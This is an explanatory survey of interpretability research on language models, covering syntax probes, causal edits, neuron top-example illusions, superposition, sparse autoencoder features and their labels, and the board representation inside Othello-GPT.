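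BERT then became more likely to choose "are", which agrees with "officers". The probability of an error, originally 8%, rose by up to 14 percentage points. Edits along random directions didn't produce this pattern. The expected effect appeared only in the middle layers, although probes could detect the clause boundaries in every layer. A map of the boundaries in an early or late layer could therefore look convincing even though they have no detectable effect on BERT's choice of verb there.

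The largest effect came from a simpler property, whether the subject is singular or plural. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) found a few perpendicular directions $b_j$ that separate the two, and changed each vector by

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lambda_j b_j$$

where $\lambda_j$ is how far $h$ extends along $b_j$. Setting $\alpha=1$ erases the information, and $\alpha=2$ reflects the vector to the opposite side. Their main results use $\alpha=5$ and eight directions, which puts the vector four times as far out on the opposite side. When they did this at every position in layer 8, BERT went from choosing the correct verb 91.7% of the time to choosing the wrong one 84.6% of the time. Smaller values of $\alpha$ had the same kind of effect, but weaker.

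Such a large edit could simply have damaged the model, but it didn't affect BERT's predictions for words other than nouns and verbs. Edits along eight random directions made those predictions far worse. This is strong evidence that BERT uses these directions for agreement. It doesn't show that BERT uses whole parse trees, which contain far more information than a choice between singular and plural.

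Such tests have given weaker results for grammar in the attention weights. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences such as "The woman by the window is", they forced these heads to attend only to "window" and checked whether GPT-2 then preferred "dusty" to "amused". On their scale, 1 means the model responds as it does to "The woman is", and 0 means it responds as it does to "The window is". The average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the woman as the subject.

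Timkey and Linzen repeated the experiment with randomly chosen heads. The random heads had a larger effect than the four subject heads in 12% of simulated comparisons, or in 3.5% when the researchers measured changes to all possible next words. The subject heads seem to matter a little, but GPT-2 can probably get the same information in other ways.

### Syntax probes on newer models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with more accurate probes make fewer grammatical mistakes, as might be expected if probes recover the grammar that models rely on. Manning, who had helped invent the structural probe, was a co-author. Across 32 models with up to 8 billion weights, the study found no significant overall relationship between probe accuracy and how often a model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. On individual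 sentences, the probe's success in finding the link on which the grammar depended matched the model's success in handling the sentence only 40% to 60% of the time.

A comparison across models can't rule out that an individual model uses its parse trees, but it does mean that a high probe score is a poor indicator of how well a model has learned grammar.

Probes may also detect distinctions that their training trees lack. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, compared questions such as "What did she think he ate?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she see him eat?" in 13 models. In all three, the trees join the eater to the verb with one link. But at most layers of every model, the probe's distance between those two words was shorter in the "think" question than in the "see" question, and longer in the "expect" question.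 Chen and Chin connect the difference to a theory in which clauses form units of different sizes.

Chen and Chin then patched in the activations of a different main verb, leaving the words of the embedded clause unchanged. In 8 of the 13 models, this moved two of the probe's distances in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. The patch affects what the probe measures later in the network, but they leave open whether the models' output depends on it.

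### Curves instead of straight directions

Most of these edits assume that a property varies along a straight line. That is reasonable for singular and plural, but quantities with many values can follow a curve.

In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict when a line will end. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They averaged the model's activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance. A curve keeps neighbouring counts easier to tell apart than a single line would, without using a separate dimension for each one. A linear probe still predicted the count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$), so a probe's success does not by itself show that a model stores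 a quantity along one direction.

PCA can produce curves from any smoothly changing sequence, so the picture needed a test. Removing the subspace that contained the curve harmed the model's predictions mainly where a line break came next. Gurnee and colleagues also took a line with 42 characters and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

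Making this change in only six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The researchers also traced attention heads that rotate the curve for the current count to align it with a similar curve for the line width, so the computation uses the curve's shape.

The result may not carry over fully to other models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a similar spiral in another model, but removing a three-dimensional version of it had little effect on line breaks within the usual range of widths, and errors grew only for longer lines.

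If a model's activations follow a curve, steering them in a straight line may move them to values they never normally take. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared steering along the curve with steering in a straight line in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as which letter comes four letters after M. (Letters and ages lie on open curves, while days and months form loops like those in a later section.) Steering along the curve moved the answer smoothly through the letters in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between letters that aren't neighbours. Across four tasks, outputs along the curve stayed on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs.

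Some of this is inevitable because the curve passes through the average activation for each answer, so inserting a point near the average for H should make the model answer H. A second experiment is more informative because it starts from the outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would move the answer naturally from one letter to another, and the path they found followed the curve much better than a straight line did ($R^2$ of 0.78 against 0.23). For ages, the match was weaker (0.47 against 0.24).

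*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a related problem in a model whose numerical predictions followed a bell curve. Steering in a straight line centred the predictions on the intended value but spread them too widely, while steering along the curved path kept their spread about right.

### Grids learned from a prompt

The geometry of letters and ages reflects what a model learned in training, but new structure can also form while a model reads a prompt. In a 2025 experiment, Park and colleagues assigned words to the squares of a grid that they did not show the model. The prompt listed the words in the order of a random walk between neighbouring squares. As the list grew, the words' vectors took on the arrangement of the grid, regardless of what the words usually mean. Lepori and colleagues then found that models could still fail to use this arrangement, for example when they had to name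 the word two squares to the right.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) improved the models' answers by first showing them up to 32 solved examples, each with its words in different places. A probe could recover the grid equally well with or without the examples, and the relative positions of the words hardly changed, but the examples shifted the representation into different directions. Removing those directions harmed the answers more with examples than without, relative to removing random directions in each case. This suggests that the examples helped the models use a grid they had already represented. Matsutani and colleagues note that random directions are a limited control, because removing other information relevant to the task might have a similar effect.

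## Reading a unit from the examples that excite it most

The experiments on BERT's grammar began with a property chosen in advance, such as whether a word is singular or plural. Researchers who don't know what a unit responds to often start with the unit instead. They run a large collection of texts through the network, sort the texts by the unit's activation and look for something the top few have in common. The method needs no labels and uses real inputs instead of synthesised ones. Its weakness is that the top texts depend on the collection.

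### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, applied the method to the last layer of BERT-base. They represented each sentence by the vector at a marker that begins every input, and treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron. For neuron 221, the Quora sentences that excited it most were questions about the meaning of songs, including songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. From these examples alone, a reader would conclude that the neuron responds to questions about songs.

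With the same network and a second data set, drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences opened with dates and described events as different as the Battle of Britain and plans for a football stadium. With the same network and a third data set, drawn from novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

To find out how common this was, the researchers added a random sample of Wikipedia, bringing the total to 624,712 sentences in four collections. They then made lists containing either the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each list, knowing which collection it came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

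| Sentences in the list | Number judged | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The gap between 80% and 14% is far too large to be chance, so the top sentences did resemble one another. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron has a special role. Each neuron had an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections. Some of these may come from the same list, since annotators could report more than one pattern per list.

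### How one direction collects several meanings

If the sentence vectors are points on a map, a neuron's activation is how far east a point lies. The Quora questions fill a patch in the south, and the Wikipedia sentences a patch in the north. Questions about songs happen to lie at the eastern edge of the southern patch, and sentences that open with dates at the eastern edge of the northern one. Sorting by activation therefore returns songs or dates, depending on which dataset the researcher loaded. Both can have the same activation because it doesn't depend on how far north or south a point lies.

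BERT's vectors do fall into such patches. A linear classifier given only the vectors could easily tell most of the four collections apart. This explains why the patterns change, but not why they exist. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute them mainly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the few sentences at any edge are often neighbours. They compared the similarities within each top-ten list with the similarities between its sentences and their nearest neighbours in all 768 dimensions. The two sets of similarities overlapped little, but they overlapped more for lists with a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for lists without one (0.010, p = 0.0004).

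Annotators probably also saw some patterns that weren't there, since one reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6.

The song questions on the map are a *local concept*. They form a cluster, but they don't become steadily more common in any direction. A *global concept* becomes more common in one direction from any starting point. If mathematics were a global concept that increased eastwards, sentences about mathematics would become more common further east in both patches. A *dataset-level concept* becomes more common in one direction within only one patch.

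To look for global concepts, the researchers divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each common word or symbol appeared in each group. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected from a random order. Only 1.9% of the pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections. That is far more than chance would produce across all four, so BERT has some global directions, but most trends found in one collection did not appear in all the others. The words and symbols with the most trends shared by all four collections were mainly quotation marks and common words like "can" and "is", which suggests that the global directions reflect grammar or style more than topics such as music.

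An obvious remedy is to use a more varied collection of text. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next word, using The Pile, which mixes code, books and academic writing. They report that every set of top prompts came from at least two parts of The Pile, but acknowledge that the illusion could return if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text.

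Another approach is to synthesise inputs instead of using real text. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) used gradient ascent to find the input that most excited each of 924 BERT neurons, without requiring it to be a word. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the most exciting real word. They conclude that words reveal only about 3% of what a neuron can do. But BERT never receives these artificial inputs in normal use, so the result is at least as strong a reason for caution about synthesised inputs as about real words.

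### More features than neurons

One reason why a neuron may respond to unrelated things is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small networks that had to squeeze a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature. When the features were often active, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was usually zero, the network stored more than two features, in overlapping directions.

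Suppose five features share a plane, with their directions 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the products $W^\top h$ are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of $b = -0.31$ cancels the neighbours' values, and the network recovers 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. But a single coordinate of $h$ is non-zero for several of the features, so its top examples would be a mixture of them.

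The scheme fails when features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both active, their directions add up to a vector pointing along feature 2, which lies between them. The network then outputs 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for the two that are present. Superposition therefore helps only if features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks.

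### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores features in superposition, a researcher has to find their directions without knowing them beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find them from the activations alone. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2024) and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) developed the method for language models in parallel. The second group, at Anthropic, worked with the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer.

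1. An *encoder* turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature activations, $f = \max(0,\; W_e(x-b_d)+b_e)$. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most had 4,096 features.
2. A *decoder* rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1.
3. Training on 8 billion activation vectors adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the average of this loss:

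$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

With the five directions in the plane, the autoencoder can rebuild the vector for feature 2 exactly as $d_2$, with a penalty of $\lambda$, or as $1.62\,(d_1+d_3)$, with a penalty of $3.24\lambda$. Training favours the first, which is correct. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, the exact description with the smallest penalty is $0.62\,d_2$, so the autoencoder wrongly represents them as feature 2. A learned feature is therefore a hypothesis about the network, even when the autoencoder rebuilds the vectors perfectly.

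One of the researchers scored features and neurons, without knowing which were which, on how well a single interpretation fitted each one at different levels of activation. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

### Pages for features

A paper has no room to present 4,096 features, so Bricken and colleagues published an interactive browser with a page for each. A page shows the passages that activate the feature most, passages that activate it less, and a histogram of how often each activation level occurs. It also lists the tokens whose next-token scores the feature raises or lowers. The browser can compute this list without running the model on any text, by multiplying the feature's direction by the weights that lead from the MLP to the output. Coloured underlines show which predictions get better or worse when the feature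 is ablated. A second view shows all the features active on each token of a text.

Neuronpedia, a public website, offers similar pages, called *feature dashboards*, for many models. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, visitors can test a feature on their own text, use it to steer a model, or search the site's 50 million features and other vectors. The site also hosts the demonstration of Gemma Scope 2, a very large collection of interpretability tools that Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025 for Google's Gemma 3 models.

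Language models write most of the labels on these pages. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled one feature of Gemma 3 27B "dashboard development. managed dashboard projects" on Neuronpedia. The examples on that page come from 238,145 prompts, all from collections of chatbot conversations. Another page labels a feature "phrases related to website features and user engagement". The tokens this feature promotes most include "Href" and "onLoad", which fit the label, and "797" and "ureau", which don't. The feature is active on roughly 190 of 3.1 million sampled tokens (0.006%).

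### Whether the pages escape the illusion

Sparse features have one advantage over BERT's neurons because they are zero on nearly all text. Neuron 221 has some activation on every sentence, so every collection has a top ten. A sparse feature has fewer activations that could reflect an unrelated meaning, and a collection without its concept may not activate it at all. But a page that draws only on chatbot conversations can't show what the feature does in novels or code, and the top examples can't show what it does at lower activations.

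Bricken and colleagues examined the whole range of activations for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Their share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% at high activations. More generally, high activations fitted the interpretations better than low ones. The poorer fit at low activations is less serious because they have less effect on the output of a one-layer model, but it could mean that the learned direction is slightly wrong.

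*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports much less favourable results. Three experts examined features of Gemma 2 9B, using examples from four levels of activation and labels written by three language models. Each expert gave final verdicts on about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended them to all 16,384. The labels explained an estimated 45% to 51% of the features well. Most of the failures were features with no coherent pattern, which better labelling cannot fix. The percentages are rough, because the classifier's predictions agreed poorly with a slower check of 233 features (F1 scores of 0.23 to 0.29, against 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own verdicts). However, those 233 features included many hard cases, and all three experts found the same main cause of failure.

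### Scoring the labels

Because there can be millions of features, researchers also use language models to check the labels. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a protocol in which GPT-4 reads five of the passages that most excite a feature and writes an explanation. GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation on each token of ten other passages, five that excite the feature strongly and five chosen at random. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

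This mostly tests whether a label can separate strong activations from none, so a label that fits only the top examples can still score well. Bricken and colleagues drew half their test passages from the full range of activations, and Anthropic's model Claude still predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons. They also tested the labels against effects, by having Claude judge from the label alone whether a token was among those the feature or neuron promoted. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a useful check because the autoencoder wasn't trained on those effects.

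The test passages can also reveal the answer. In *fuzzing*, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit a label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In 91% of the passages that activated a feature, the middle token had the strongest activation. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the label, gave 97.9% accuracy (averaged over passages with and without the feature), while the language models scored 83.8%. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. Under a more cautious assumption about their positions, the shortcut still scored 88.0%.

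The language models showed little sign of using this shortcut, although only a few passages could have revealed it. The labels do contain information. When Chen cut passages at random positions, one model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.33 when it received the correct labels, but at only 0.01 when it received labels for other features. Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best score possible without the label.

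Some newer methods avoid parts of this process. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) includes a test in which the judge must spot an intruder among a feature's examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates labels from a feature's direction instead of its top passages, so the labelling step doesn't require choosing a collection of text. The labels still need testing on varied text.

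### Cases a feature misses

Top examples show where a feature is active, but not where it should have been active and wasn't. The Arabic feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-" in a random sample, and another feature was active in exactly those places. An expert in Kim and colleagues' study found a feature for words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford". It appeared to cover all of them except "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked right by itself, and the expert noticed the odd division only when comparing the two pages.

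In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured such gaps by giving a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asking for ten similar ones, and counting how many of the new passages also activated it. Most of the features they tested in Gemma 2 2B did well. But of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

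The quality of the new passages didn't explain the failures. Human judges who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the original examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of real examples. The true share of unreliable features may be higher than 82 in 1,347, because the researchers had excluded rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, so the features in a larger dictionary may be more specific but less complete.

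A feature whose top examples are all harmful requests might still fail to activate on many other harmful requests, and its page would look just as convincing. This matters if someone wants to use the feature to flag such requests. Users can quickly look for these gaps by typing new sentences into Neuronpedia, provided they try sentences that might prove the label wrong.

### Ablation and steering as checks

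Researchers also ablate features, or steer with them, to check whether the model uses them. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the text, and the output matched their interpretation. These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the feature when it writes Arabic script. The feature doesn't respond to all Arabic text, which these interventions don't reveal. A later section describes another control, autoencoders trained on networks with random weights.

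Ranking features by the size of their effect can also mislead. In some models, a single component dominates the activations, and an autoencoder may use several features to rebuild it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the features with the largest ablation effects are often among these, and that they change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. Handling the dominant component separately made the top-ranked features more reproducible in the affected models. A researcher who finds a feature by its effect should therefore check that a second autoencoder finds it too, as Bricken and colleagues did for the Arabic feature in a separately trained transformer.

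## The board inside Othello-GPT

Labels on a language model's features are hard to check because nobody knows what the model ought to represent. Checking is easier with a board game, where anyone can work out the position from the moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello in *Emergent World Representations* to test whether a network trained only on lists of moves represents the board position.

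Othello is played on a board of 64 squares with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and all the trapped discs flip. A disc can change colour many times in a game.

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It gets no explicit information that C4 is next to C5, that there are two colours or that discs flip. It learned to predict the next move by training on 20 million games of random legal moves, and a second copy trained on about 112,000 championship games.

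The top prediction of the network trained on random games was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board with probes

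Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the vector at the latest move whether each square was empty, black or white. Answering "empty" every time would be wrong about 47% of the time. The lowest error rates in any layer were:

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

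The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The two-layer probe recovered almost the whole board from the network trained on random games but did badly on the untrained network, so the probe probably wasn't computing the board itself.

They also used PCA to plot the probe's weights for each square and joined neighbouring squares with lines. The plots for the trained networks looked somewhat like a board, but the plot for the untrained network also showed a jumbled grid.

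### Flipping a disc from the inside

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it:

1. They ran the network on part of a game and chose a square to change, for example from white to black.
2. At a middle layer, they changed the vector $x$ at the latest move by gradient descent until the probe $p$ read the edited board $B'$, where $L$ measures the mismatch between the two:

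$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x),\,B')}{\partial x}$$

3. They computed the next layer and edited its vector as well, because information about the original board can return from activations they hadn't edited. They repeated this up to the last layer.
4. They counted how many moves were legal on the edited board, took that number of top predictions, and added up the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out.

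Suppose black is to move and three squares in a row are empty, white and black. Black can play on the empty square. If the edit turns the white disc black, there is no longer a disc to trap in that row, so the move should disappear from the top predictions unless another line makes it legal.

The edited network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions that can occur in a game, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the edited boards. An illegal move among the top predictions counts as two errors because it also displaces a legal move, so 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in every 17 positions. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

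The impossible boards are a demanding test because no training game led to them. An edit that damaged the network might change its predictions, but would be unlikely to produce the correct moves for a particular impossible board. The correct predictions after editing are therefore strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues turned the same edit into a picture. For a predicted move $m$, they changed the representation of one square $s$ at a time and recorded how far the move's probability fell:

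$$S_s = P(m) - P(m \mid s \text{ edited})$$

A *latent saliency map* colours each square of the board by this value, after subtracting the board's average.

Every colour in a latent saliency map comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed something in the model and measured the effect. A heatmap of the probe's output would show what the activations contain, and one of attention weights would show which past moves a head draws on, but the model's prediction might not depend on either.

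For the random-game network, the strongly coloured squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. The championship network's maps also highlighted many other squares, which Li and colleagues attribute to strategy. This is plausible because good moves depend on the whole board, but the probe misread at least 9% of squares in this network, so some of the extra highlighting may come from imprecise edits.

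A square can matter even if it is pale on the map. Suppose a black move traps three white discs in a row. Turning the disc nearest the move black makes the move illegal, but turning the second one black leaves the first trapped, so only the nearest disc stands out on the map. If two separate lines make a move legal, editing a disc in either line has little effect, and the map may highlight neither. Similarly, ablating a component has little effect when the network contains a backup for it.

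### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear. Neel Nanda found that it was linear in a personal project, described in the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes on the same network. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. The probes' accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

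The labels make such a difference because a disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black disc | mine | yours |
| White disc | yours | mine |

A single weighted sum cannot combine the two facts in this way, which is also why the small network in the first section needed two hidden units. A probe that correctly separated empty squares from occupied ones but assigned disc colours at random would be right about 76.5% of the time, close to the accuracy of the linear probes for black and white.

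The new labels also made the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the vector at each layer, without gradient descent. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the new labels.

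Li and colleagues drew a board with the right discs in the right places, but they classified the discs as black or white, as someone watching a game naturally would. Othello-GPT predicts moves for each player in turn, and the rules are the same for both, so it is simpler to represent whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Nanda and colleagues call the mistake "projecting our preconceptions". A probe may fail because researchers gave it the wrong labels. If it succeeds only with a more flexible design, it may be translating the network's categories into the researchers' own.

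Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same coding in Othello networks they trained. They edited one layer at a time and found that changes in the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, although the probes there were 99.5% accurate. A one-layer version, which played legal moves about 95% of the time, also encoded the board without appearing to use it. In both cases, a picture of the encoded board would look convincing even though the encoding didn't seem to affect the network's moves.

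### Shared structure in 192 directions

The linear probes use a separate direction for every combination of 64 squares and three labels, or 192 in all. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions share parts. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label, and scores every combination by

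$$\text{score}_{s,c} = r_s^\top B\, f_c$$

Here $B$ is a matrix computed linearly from the network's activations. The probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many weights as the separate linear probes. When a general-purpose method compressed the linear probes to about the same size, they reached only 85%, so dividing the directions into squares and labels captures real structure.

When Lee and colleagues drew the 64 square vectors in three dimensions, they saw a saddle-shaped sheet with the rows and columns in order. In the original vectors, the number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. The figure was 24% when they replaced the network's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each disc or empty square, and 3% for a probe trained on randomly coloured boards. Some of the board's shape therefore comes from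 the positions that occur in games, but the network's activations add a good deal more.

Edits based on this probe also changed the predicted moves almost perfectly. But Lee and colleagues claim only that Othello-GPT's directions can be factored into squares and labels, not that the model stores the two separately.

### One algorithm or many local rules

The edits don't show how the network computes the state of the board or how it uses that state to predict a move. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues suggest that the network uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

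One such rule applies when a player places a disc on A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied. The network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the player who moved. This is often right, because the move may have captured those discs, but the rule also applies when it shouldn't, and later layers correct the mistake. The probe's reading of a square often changes back and forth between layers, as we would expect if the network were adding up many unreliable rules.

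Lin and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect the patterns of discs that make a move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns, and 610 neurons matched groups of them almost perfectly (F1 scores above 0.99). Ablating one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons suppress moves. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corner moves are impossible at the start of a game and more common near the end.

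Nanda and colleagues had found another sign of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board still worked in these positions, leaving an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without an edit. The network seems to use the board alongside simpler methods.

Readers made two main replies in the comments on Lin and colleagues' post. The first is that any algorithm may look like a collection of local checks when it runs in parallel. A short program can loop over the squares and test each one for a legal move, but a transformer has to test them all at once, with separate neurons for different squares.

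The second reply is that a transformer's architecture prevents it from updating the board one move at a time for a whole game. A program would normally find which discs a move flips by starting from the board after the previous move, but in a transformer each of these steps needs a later layer. If the model finishes the board for move 29 in layer 5, it can use that board to compute move 30 only in layer 6, and can use the result to compute move 31 only in layer 7. With eight layers and up to 60 moves, it has to work from partly computed boards, and rules that are usually right may be close to the best it can do.

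These replies explain why a good solution might look like a bag of rules, but they don't show that the rules form a compact algorithm. It would help to compare the rules for different squares, because if they were mostly copies of a few rules shifted around the board, a short description could generate them all. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, offer a way to collect the rules, using decision trees to describe which board states activate each neuron. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the network may also have learned a single succinct algorithm.

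### When the network breaks the rules

The network's illegal moves are worth studying because local rules might fail in unusual positions. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had the random-game network generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. 885 of the games were legal throughout, which works out to about 0.2% of moves being illegal. Li and colleagues reported a much lower rate, 0.01%, but they counted only the network's top prediction for each position.

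Cao and colleagues also plot the probability of an illegal move, which reaches 7.1% near the end of the game. The caption presents this as the risk at the next move, but according to the appendix it is the risk accumulated over the game so far.

The researchers then replaced single moves in existing games with illegal ones. Some placed a disc on an occupied square, some trapped no opposing discs, and some would have been legal only for the other player. Linear probes distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They distinguished all four kinds of move (legal and the three illegal kinds) with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

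A second detector needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the network's activations travel from one move to the next:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1}\rVert$$

Here $z_t$ is the vector at move $t$ in a middle layer. Steps tend to be unusually short after an illegal move. The detector compares each step's length with the normal length for that point in the game, then compares the average over the four steps starting at the suspect move with the average over the four before it. A randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one 68% of the time, or 75% with the best of eight sparse autoencoders. The detector is too weak for practical use. Without an autoencoder, it catches about two thirds of illegal moves at its best threshold but also flags about a third of legal ones.

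The researchers inserted these illegal moves, so the results show how the network responds to them, but not whether its activations could be used to predict an illegal move it is about to make. Cao and colleagues also leave causal tests to future work.

Cao and colleagues' plot of the probe directions on a plane shows legal moves and the three violations in separate groups. However, it preserves the order of the angles between directions less well (0.504) than the same method does for data without any structure (0.574). They advise readers to use the plot only to see which groups separate, and to take the angles from a table of the original directions.

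### What counts as a world model

Researchers often describe Othello-GPT as having a *world model*, but they use the term in different ways. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition based on a network's internals. A network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn its activations into a simplified description of whatever produced the data. They add further conditions to exclude trivial cases:

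- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can recover the same description from the input. Knowing which squares are occupied doesn't qualify, because the list of moves already shows this. Knowing who owns each disc is harder because it depends on the flips.
- It is *emergent* if the output doesn't already contain it in a simple form. A list of legal moves reveals little about who owns most of the discs.
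- It is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the expected way, as the edits to Othello-GPT did.

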